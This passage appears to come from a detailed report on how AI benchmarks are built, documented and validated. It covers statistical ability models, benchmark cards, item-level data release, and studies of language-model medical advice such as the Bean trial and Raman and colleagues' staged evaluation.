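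Format also affected the rankings. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that a language model grades. Sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a label did. But the two effects are hard to separate because, among the benchmarks compared, language models grade nearly all the refusal tests and none of the reasoning tests.

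Safety benchmarks can agree weakly even when each is well built. "Bias" covers many behaviours, and a model may treat men and women alike in hiring decisions but still complete stories with stereotypes. Desai and colleagues compare concepts like this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up scores for five signs that need not be correlated. A developer who reports one bias score should name the behaviour it covers.

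### Separating size, ability and error

Much of the agreement between benchmarks may come from model size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns proposed the structured capabilities model to account for this. It has two steps:

ability = weight × log(model size) + the part that size does not explain

score on a task = a weighted sum of abilities + error specific to that task

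The calculation first adjusts the scores for guessing and for the way they level off near the top and bottom of the scale.

Suppose models of a certain size average 60% on four carefulness tests, and one model of that size scores 70% on three of them and 85% on the fourth. Size accounts for the 60%. The extra 10 points appear on every test, so the statistical model treats them as ability beyond what size predicts. The other 15 points appear on only one test, so they count as error, which perhaps came from leaked answers or a lenient grader. Earlier methods accounted for size or error, but not both. Standard factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores, allows for error but ignores size, so the "general ability" it finds may largely be size. Methods based on scaling laws include size but treat quirks of individual benchmarks as ability.

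Kearns applied the method to 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by model size, so size explains only part of the agreement.

A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the adjusted scores but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the adjustment.

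Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating how the best fifth of models scored on it. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for the method based on scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis has a clear method for separating the three influences, but only weak evidence that the resulting abilities predict scores better.

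### Models trained alike

All these correlations come from models trained on much the same web text with similar methods. Two benchmarks could rank models alike because developers with more money improve everything at once, even if the benchmarks measure different capabilities. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores rise together among children aged five to fifteen because both rise with age. Many models are also near-copies of one another. A simple calculation counts a thousand variants of one base model as a thousand separate cases, though they may provide little more evidence than the original.

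Researchers can correct for the near-copies. Desai and colleagues calculated the intervals for their relabelling test by resampling whole model families, and the intervals for both positive results stayed above zero. They also found similar patterns in the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, controlling for each model's size and submitter. They still found a strong general ability, which rose steadily with size.

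The same analysis also found some specific abilities. After the researchers removed the effect of general ability, the remaining score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended on how developers had tuned a model and hardly at all on its size. This is good evidence that IFEval measures something besides general ability. But when the researchers shuffled the items among the six benchmarks at random, flexible versions of their statistical model still fitted well, so the benchmarks' names explain only part of the remaining pattern.

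These controls don't remove everything the models have in common, since different families also learn from similar text. The relabelling test compares one set of correlations with another, so this shared training could distort the result if it raises some correlations more than others. Reasoning benchmarks follow general ability closely and many bias benchmarks do not, so any score that depends on general ability will look closer to reasoning. Desai and colleagues suggest how to remove general ability from their comparisons, but did not do so. Their result for BBQ-accuracy is good evidence that the score is a poor measure of bias, and weaker evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.

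Changing the items avoids the objection, because the comparison needs only one model. The hospital's designers could add the weight to the requests that lack it and change nothing else. A model that prompts the user for the weight only when it is missing has detected the gap. Giving a dose in both cases shows that the model has not detected it, while prompting for the weight in both cases may be something the model does whether or not the weight is there.

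### From these items to similar ones

Even an accurately named benchmark contains only some of the items its designers could have written. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the two quantities introduced earlier: accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

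Running a model 100 times on each of the hospital's 50 dosing problems would show its accuracy on those 50 almost exactly. Estimating its accuracy on other dosing problems more precisely would require adding more problems to the test.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question,

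where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The formula is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed number to estimate and each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population, usually a bell curve.

If ability is 1, *p* is 73% on a question of average difficulty (0), 50% on one of difficulty 1, and 88% on one of difficulty −1. Expected accuracy on similar questions is the average of *p* over the bell curve of difficulties. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, that average is about 65%, lower than the 73% for a question of average difficulty.

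Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary, the mixed model and the plain average gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but different margins of error. The margin for accuracy on similar questions was widest with the plain average, narrower when several runs per question were averaged, and narrowest with the mixed model. The usual formula gave margins that were too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because it treats differences between questions as random variation even though the questions are fixed.

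Chemistry questions had particularly high estimated difficulty for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to these estimates. Designers who use such labels to balance a benchmark may therefore get a different mix of difficulties from the one they intended.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models tended to give the same result each time they repeated a question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacies task, the questions were more similar in difficulty and the results less consistent between runs. To estimate the scores more precisely, it would help more to add questions to the penguin task and to repeat the fallacies task more times.

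The narrower margins depend on assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data. They also depend on which items count as "similar". If the hospital's designers wrote the items, the wider population consists of the other items they might have written, which may differ from what nurses send.

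## Writing down assumptions and limits

The hospital's designers know how their 200 items differ from what nurses send. Another hospital that downloads the benchmark a year later will have only the items and some published scores, and its staff will have to guess the rest unless the designers provide a benchmark card. The table shows what that card might include.

| What to record | The hospital's entry | Why a later user needs it |
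|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare models before a trial on the wards | A benchmark that ranks models well may not show whether any of them is good enough |
| Construct | Giving a dose when the request is complete, and otherwise asking about the missing or conflicting fact; excludes arithmetic | Other people may mean something else by "careful" |
| Population of tasks | Single messages in English, modelled on one hospital's queried prescriptions, 20 of each of ten types | Scores may not carry over to other requests or to a different mix |
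| Harness | One attempt per item, default settings, no tools | A different setup can change the score |
| Baseline | 20 ward pharmacists from other hospitals, also without tools, averaged 93% | Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether 78% is good |
| Scoring | A language model sorts replies into "gives a dose", "asks about the right fact" and "other"; all items count equally | A user may care much more about some errors than others |
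| Known errors | 2 of 50 sampled passes should have been failures | A small lead may come from the grader |
| Uses not supported | Checking that doses are right; replacing a pharmacist's review; judging conversations | Readers may otherwise apply the score to the decision they happen to face |
| Version and date | Version 1.1, June 2026 | Repairs change scores, and newer models may have trained on the items |

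Most of the designers' numbered assumptions have an obvious place on this card. The assumption that nurses send a single message belongs under the population of tasks, and the assumption that the grader can tell a real question from a passing remark belongs under scoring.

A precise definition of the construct also limits the claims that evaluators can make, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome. The hospital's benchmark directly measures whether a model asks, but nobody has checked whether models that ask more often cause fewer overdoses.

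Another AAIMES Network post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds conflicts of interest to the list. A later user would want to know if the hospital's designers had a stake in one of the models.

The population of tasks matters a great deal when users want to estimate harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combine a model's refusal rate for each kind of harmful request with the share of real chatbot requests that are of that kind:

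frequency of answered requests = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of a benchmark's requests for hateful or toxic text and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.14% and 5.93% of requests. Multiplying each share by the fraction the model did not refuse gives the estimated share of all requests that fall in each category and get an answer, which is about 0.007% for hateful or toxic text and 0.9% for sexual content. The two refusal rates are only about 10 points apart, but the model would answer requests for sexual content roughly 130 times as often. The paper's own table has a lower figure for sexual content, 0.12%, which does not follow from its inputs. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests at about the same rate as the benchmark's.

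### Three formats and two drafts

Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-section template for designers to fill in, called *BenchmarkCards*. (Raman and colleagues use the same name for a separate proposal.) Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) set out 27 mandatory and recommended questions in *Eval Factsheets*. They worry about hidden assumptions, as when two benchmarks define "reasoning" in incompatible ways and a reader compares the scores anyway. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead use software to gather existing records into a database with 28 fields, which cover individual test results as well as the benchmarks themselves.

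| | BenchmarkCards (Sokol and colleagues) | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goal and intended audience | Model development, choice between models, deployment or research | Goals and context |
| Construct | Goal and tasks, but no field for a definition | Capabilities and properties measured | Constructs tested and evidence of validity |
| Population of tasks | Source, domains, languages and size | Sources, size, splits, and whether the data changes | Task types, item development and splits |
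| Harness | Optional, under methodology | Access to the model and test procedure | Prompt and output settings, plus limits for agents |
| Scoring | Metrics, formulas and how to read them | Whether people, software or a model judges | Metric, scoring rule and the judge's settings |
| Known weaknesses | Limitations and validation | Contamination, threats to validity and sources of variation | Limitations, contamination and risk labels |
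| Version and date | No field | Release date | Whether the benchmark is active, retired or replaced |

BenchmarkCards has a baseline field for the scores of established models or systems, so the hospital would need to add its pharmacists' scores. Evaluation Cards lists baselines among the things to report before a test begins.

BenchmarkCards also has a field for out-of-scope uses, which is easy to fill in badly. The example card for the bias benchmark BBQ lists "Deploying models without addressing biases". That is sensible advice for developers, but it doesn't identify a conclusion the score can't support. It would be more useful to warn that, as Desai and colleagues found, BBQ's accuracy score is a poor measure of bias.

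Evaluation Cards specifies more exactly which score a claim refers to. A developer might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH". The database records that number as accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500, in a collection compiled by Artificial Analysis. These details help a reader avoid comparing it with a score on another part of MATH.

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, overlaps with these formats and covers the whole procedure of testing a language model with automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST notice that accompanied the draft in January 2026, describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers, who commented on the draft, cite practices on sharing evaluation details and making qualified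 claims. In the draft, NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside averages.

AI 300-1 is closer to a card. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets, including evaluation datasets, and another for models. It leaves out complete AI systems because documentation practice for them is less mature. The dataset template suits the hospital's items, but the hospital would need to describe the harness and the grader elsewhere because they are not part of a dataset.

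Both drafts are voluntary, and neither appears to have been final by late November 2026. At that point, the news page of NIST's AI centre listed two related reports, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-2. Comments on AI 300-1 closed on 16 September, and its wording could still change considerably. NIST plans to publish a final version and submit it to a US standards committee, which may propose it as an international standard.

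### What is missing from present documentation

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) stated which risks they left out. For example, a benchmark that tests whether users can get a model to answer requests it should refuse might use only single messages, without mentioning that a user could overcome the model's refusals over a long conversation. Failing to state such exclusions matters more because 170 of the benchmarks (81%) tested only known risks with predefined prompts. A reader who sees a good score and no list of exclusions may conclude that the model is safe in general.

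In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts every failure the same, as the exact-match scoring of the dosing problems did. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels, such as an industry standard.

Reuel and colleagues examined the wider public record, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They first checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to repeat it. For an ordinary benchmark, this meant only the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also needed details such as the harness and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail. The output limit, which was central to the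 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, was missing from 95.6%.

Developers documented their own tests less fully than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of them on average.

The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or 10.7%. This probably understates what designers have written, and is a better measure of how much a user can find in one place. Many of the fields come from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other 424, the information may be in a paper that the software hadn't processed.

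Readers can also rarely check one party's result against another's, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups where several organisations had used the same metric, the results differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error, but nobody can tell which without the settings.

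### Whether cards change what people do

Sokol and colleagues tested their cards in two small studies. They had GPT-4o-mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers. They then interviewed ten people with experience evaluating models, eight of whom were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The interviewees explained how they chose benchmarks, read an example card and gave their opinion of it. Most thought cards like this would help them choose benchmarks. More than half asked for sample items or a comparison with similar benchmarks.

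In the other study, designers checked the draft card for their own benchmark. In 10 of the 25 responses, they said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Other designers corrected the dataset size or the method description, and some thought the listed risks did not apply.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the cards support better decisions, but they measured opinions and did not compare the choices of people with and without a card. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, with a similar result. One policy interviewee called the time saved "huge", but nobody measured it, and a systematic study of how people use the cards has yet to be done. Bordes and colleagues applied their questions to three well-known benchmarks, which shows that the format can describe different kinds of test.

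There seems to be no direct evidence yet that any of these formats changes how people later use a score. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving two groups of buyers the same benchmark papers and only one group the cards as well. Each buyer would choose a benchmark for a described purpose and write a sentence on what a given score shows. Experts who didn't know which group a buyer was in could then judge the choices and count the overbroad claims. Testing whether cards affect real purchases or releases would take longer, because researchers would have to follow the decisions.

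Writing a card may be worth the effort even if few people read it. Amironesei and Dunietz note that describing how tests cover the intended uses can reveal cases that the tests have missed. The hospital's designers might write "single messages only" and realise they should add conversations.

### The case for releasing results item by item

A card contains the designers' own account of their benchmark. To check that account, other researchers need item-level data: the text of each item, the test conditions, and each model's reply and score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish this data by default, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

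The researchers use part of the archive to examine bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. In one item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items by which models tended to get them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Although the task is supposed to measure deduction, models therefore seem to differ partly in which animals they tend to name, a pattern that can't be seen in the average scores.

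Reviewers can also use item-level data to run a routine check from educational testing. An item's discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their total scores on the rest of the benchmark. One item in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had a discrimination of 0.84 across 66 models, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. Other items had near-zero or negative discrimination. An item that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key, so reviewers should look at it first.

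Publishing test items risks contamination, because the items can end up in training data. Supporters of release reply that developers can use a standard archive to filter known items out of that data, while outsiders can check models' replies for leaks. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it. The AAIMES Network post warns that developers can also generate new training material from released items. It concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially.

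Advocates of release accept some withholding, and suggest keeping back part of the set, limiting access to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay. If a benchmark's items are already public, releasing the models' replies adds comparatively little exposure. Openness has also helped before, when outsiders found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public problems.

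A delay doesn't help if an item contains instructions for making a weapon. The AAIMES Network post recommends that evaluators describe how they created and validated a dataset with such items, add harmless synthetic examples, and share the items only with vetted recipients who need them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale published results for about 30 models but withholds the data so that models cannot train on it.

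NIST also runs a service for private datasets, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Researchers can submit a dataset and receive the scores of leading models, and developers can submit a model for testing without seeing the data. Outsiders can't check these datasets for wrong answers, so they depend on the people with access to do it well. Publishing which models passed which items, without the items' text, would partly help. Other researchers could then calculate each item's discrimination, but they couldn't see why an item behaved oddly or produce findings like the bAbI result, which required the answers.

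Evaluators can share the replies from a finished test without running the models again, but they have to convert the files to a common format, check them and upload them. OpenEval is building converters for widely used harnesses to reduce this work. It acknowledges that somebody must also maintain the archive and persuade others to contribute, and that no research group can sustain this alone.

Reuel and colleagues note that few people have used forms and checklists of this kind in the past, and the policy staff they interviewed had little time for technical detail. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that unnecessary material makes it harder for readers to find what they need. Reuel and colleagues respond with two views of the same record. The short one states in plain language what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use, and the long one lists the missing settings.

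Software fills in most of the cards' fields, so designers have less to write. But the software can make mistakes, like those that designers corrected in Sokol and colleagues' cards. A wrong entry under "main caveat" could do more harm than a blank one, so someone who knows the benchmark should at least check the short version.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Model P scored highest of the six models on the hospital's carefulness test. Suppose its developer writes, "Independent tests show that Model P handles prescriptions almost as carefully as a pharmacist and is safe to use on hospital wards." Here are the test results by kind of request.

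| Kind of request | Items | Model P | Average pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Missing a fact | 100 | 87 | 94 |
| Containing a conflict | 60 | 30 | 53 |
| All items | 200 | 156 (78%) | 186 (93%) |
| Weighted by how often each kind occurs at the hospital | | 93.6% | 96.5% |

The developer could defend "almost" with the weighted scores, which are only 3 points apart. That comparison is fair for this hospital as long as its mix of requests stays the same. However, a 3-point gap means about 30 more mishandled requests in every 1,000, and the average obscures the model's main weakness, which is catching conflicts. The model missed half of them, while pharmacists missed about 12%. The gap would be wider at a hospital with more conflicting records.

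The word "carefully" is also misleading, because the construct excludes arithmetic. If a request is complete, a reply that gives ten times the right dose still passes.

Calling a model "safe to use on hospital wards" makes a claim about patients, whom the benchmark's designers did not observe. The claim also doesn't specify whether anyone will check the model's replies. Princeton University researchers recommend that evaluators qualify their claims on this point, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. They also advise against treating a single run as proof that a model is reliable.

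With its limits included, the claim might read:

> In June 2026, Model P responded correctly to 156 of 200 written dosing requests (78%) in a single run, at its default settings and without tools. The 95% confidence interval for similar requests is about 72% to 83%. This does not account for grading errors, which affected 2 of 50 sampled passes. Ward pharmacists averaged 93%. Of the 60 requests with conflicting facts, the model queried 30 and pharmacists queried 53. The requests were single messages in English, modelled on one hospital's records. The test did not check whether doses were correct or how patients fared, and its results do not justify using the model without a pharmacist's review.

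The developer will probably object that this is too long for an advertisement. A shorter version could read, "In a 200-item test, Model P queried 73% of dosing requests with missing or conflicting facts, and pharmacists queried 92%." It should link to the card because it omits the harness, the date and the origin of the requests. But it names the behaviour the designers measured, and a hospital reading it would know to keep a pharmacist involved.

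## Testing a benchmark's assumptions in a new setting

Suppose a children's clinic reads the corrected claim about Model P and wants to put the model in a phone app that tells parents how much medicine to give. The hospital's designers based the benchmark's items on requests from ward staff and never studied parents. The clinic can find several differences like this by comparing the benchmark card with its own plans, but the card doesn't show how much each one matters.

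In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this situation that sorts a benchmark's assumptions by the evidence needed to test them. A task assumption is that the benchmark's inputs and interactions resemble those in actual use. The clinic can test this with conversation data, for example by running the model on messages that parents have written. An outcome assumption is that a good score leads to a good real-world result. To test this, the clinic has to observe outcomes, such as the dose a parent measures out after reading the reply.

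Let *P*_B be the distribution of prompts and replies in the benchmark, and *P*_D the distribution in use. Task assumptions are those that researchers can test by checking whether *P*_B = *P*_D. Outcome assumptions involve facts outside both distributions, so comparing the two can't settle them.

### From the card to a trial

The procedure, which Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation, has five steps:

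1. Compare the card with the new setting and list the assumptions that may fail. In the app, parents write the messages, may not know which facts matter, can reply to the model's questions, and give the dose themselves.
2. Collect real inputs. The clinic could ask parents to write what they would type and to hold test conversations with the model.
3. Test the task assumptions by measuring how far performance falls on these inputs. If it falls a long way, improve the model or collect more targeted data before going on.
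4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much depends on them and how well existing research supports them.
5. Test the most important ones with a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

The clinic can sometimes change the app so that an assumption holds. If parents misread doses, for instance, a nurse could confirm each one by phone.

Raman and colleagues expect some readers to object that all this costs too much, and reply that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples. That is optimistic, because the clinic would need about 100 messages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83%, and more than 400 of each to detect a fall to 90%. Testing that many would still cost far less than a trial.

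A statistical difference between *P*_B and *P*_D doesn't always matter. For example, parents may make more spelling mistakes than nurses, but those mistakes may not affect the model's answers. The clinic could also miss a difference by comparing the wrong features, which is why Raman and colleagues say the tests can't replace knowledge of the field.

### A trial of medical advice from language models

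Raman and colleagues illustrated the procedure by applying it to a completed randomised trial. The trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who responded to one or two scenarios as though they had the symptoms.

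The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. When the researchers scored the medical conditions participants named, they counted a response as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

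The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and checked what the models had suggested during the conversations with participants.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care | With participants: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

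The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care.

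Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant later mentioned further symptoms in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Participants also had trouble using good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

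### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues start from the models' 95% average on conditions and relax one assumption at a time.

| What is measured | Accuracy | Fall | Assumption relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a full case written by doctors | 95% | | |
| The model's answer to a single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points | Query distribution (task) |
| The model's suggestions in a conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 points | Interaction type (task) |
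| The participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 points | Decision mediation (outcome) |

If *R*_B is the error rate on the benchmark, *R*_D is the error rate in use, and Γ_*a* is the share of the difference due to assumption *a*, then

*R*_D − *R*_B = ΣΓ_*a*, or 66 − 5 = 12 + 19 + 30 = 61 points.

The two task assumptions account for 31 points and the outcome assumptions for the other 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

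How much of the drop in score researchers attribute to each assumption depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions. Suppose someone had tested conversations first, with doctors supplying the facts, and the models had scored 85% (an invented figure). The interaction type would then account for 10 points, from 95% to 85%, and the query distribution for 21, from 85% to 64%. The shares change because the effects of the two changes interact. Having a conversation may lower scores only a little when the user knows which facts matter, but much more when the user doesn't.

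The task assumptions account for 31 points in both orders. This total, which Raman and colleagues describe as independent of the order, stays the same only if the outcome assumptions are relaxed last. Participants' final accuracy (34%) was about 53% of the models' accuracy in conversation (64%). If people reading the models' answers to the doctors' full cases lost the same proportion, about 50% of them would name a relevant condition. Relaxing the outcome assumptions first would therefore account for 45 points, leaving 16 for the task assumptions.

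The claim that better benchmarks could close half of the gap is therefore fragile. The decomposition is more useful for ranking assumptions by importance, which is its intended purpose. What people do with the advice accounts for a large share of the gap in either order, so it is worth testing separately.

The 64% figure is also uncertain. The trial's own counts of how often the models mentioned a relevant condition average 69%, which would reduce the share for interaction type to 14 points and raise the last share to 35. The 61-point gap also applies only to naming a condition. Accuracy on the level of care, which determines whether someone goes to hospital, started much lower and fell much less, from 56.3% to under 44.2%.

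### The completed card

Raman and colleagues propose a BenchmarkCard that focuses on task and outcome assumptions. The benchmark's designers fill in their answers once, and each prospective user adds a judgement about their own setting. The card below shows the answers for the test of the models alone next to those for use by patients.

| Question | Type | Benchmark | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
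| What is the intended use? | | Measuring how well models identify conditions and levels of care | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven experienced doctors: three wrote them and four reviewed them | No. Patients write their own queries |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly. Patients may omit or misreport facts |
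| Are they single messages or conversations? | Task | Single messages | No. Patients and models exchange several messages |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. Patients decide |
| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | Outcome | How often the model gives the right answer | No. The result depends on what patients do with it |

A clinic that saw four "No" answers would have good reason to distrust the 95% score. But Raman and colleagues filled in both columns after the trial showed what went wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the cards. In a fair test, practitioners would complete the right-hand column before a trial and predict which assumptions would cause the largest drops in performance.

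The answers also don't show how large a gap to expect. Raman and colleagues suggest a searchable database of trials and the assumptions they tested, so a clinic could look up what happened in similar settings.

### Two more medical studies

Raman and colleagues discuss two other studies, one of which involves a task assumption that researchers could test without human users. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions. Three models based on Llama 2 diagnosed between 58.8% and 67.8% of cases correctly when they received all the information at once, but only 45.5% to 54.9% when they had to request examinations and test results themselves. These models are now old, but the study shows that a more realistic benchmark can expose a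 failed task assumption.

The other study tested a proxy outcome, a result researchers measure in place of the one they care about. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics feedback from a language model on their care plans. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

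Doctors at the clinics then examined the same patients and compared the plans from before and after the feedback, without being told which was which. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Laboratory tests showed no significant improvement in detecting malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

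For 59 patients with particularly serious or changed ratings, academic doctors who reviewed only the written notes judged that the feedback had reduced the error rate by 15.8 points. Doctors who had met the same patients saw a drop of 3.6 points, which was not significant. Abaluck and colleagues note that the academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, so their judgement isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer who relied on it alone would have reported a much larger benefit.

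Better clinical decisions may not make patients healthier. In a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The medical information service epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those given usual care. So few failures left little room for improvement, so the trial is weaker evidence about clinics where treatment fails more often.

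### Whether a benchmark can settle outcome assumptions

In a plain-language article, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman and colleagues write that outcome assumptions depend on human behaviour that no benchmark can simulate. One could try to disprove this by having language models play the patients instead of people.

Bean and colleagues tested simulated patients on their ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their results also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios that were hard for people were not reliably hard for the simulated patients, and the two groups' success at naming relevant conditions in each scenario was unrelated.

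Simulated users have similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With simulated users, agents' scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct them. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

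*ChatBench* provides the best evidence against Raman and colleagues' claim. People answered 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model, and their conversations were used to train a simulator. The models' accuracy when working alone poorly predicted people's accuracy with their help. The two differed by 21 percentage points on average when the models working alone could answer only with a letter, and by 10 points when they could write freely. GPT-4o's lead over the Llama model shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 when people used them.

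The researchers then trained a simulator on some of the conversations and tested it on questions left out of the training data. Its predictions of people's accuracy on each question correlated with the real results at 0.63 to 0.65, more than 20 points better than before training. A simulator can therefore learn something about how people use a model's advice, including whether they reach the right answer.

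The simulator learned from a behavioural study and extends what the researchers observed to new questions. Someone would have to check it again for a different group of users or a model that explains itself differently. A clinic could use it to choose between versions of an app before a trial, but would still need to run the trial.

Recorded conversations also have limitations when designers use them directly as test items. A user's second message responds to the original model's reply, so it may make no sense after a different model's reply. The records also usually end before the user acts. For the children's clinic, they might show that a parent thanked the model for recommending a 5 ml dose, but not how much medicine the parent gave the child.

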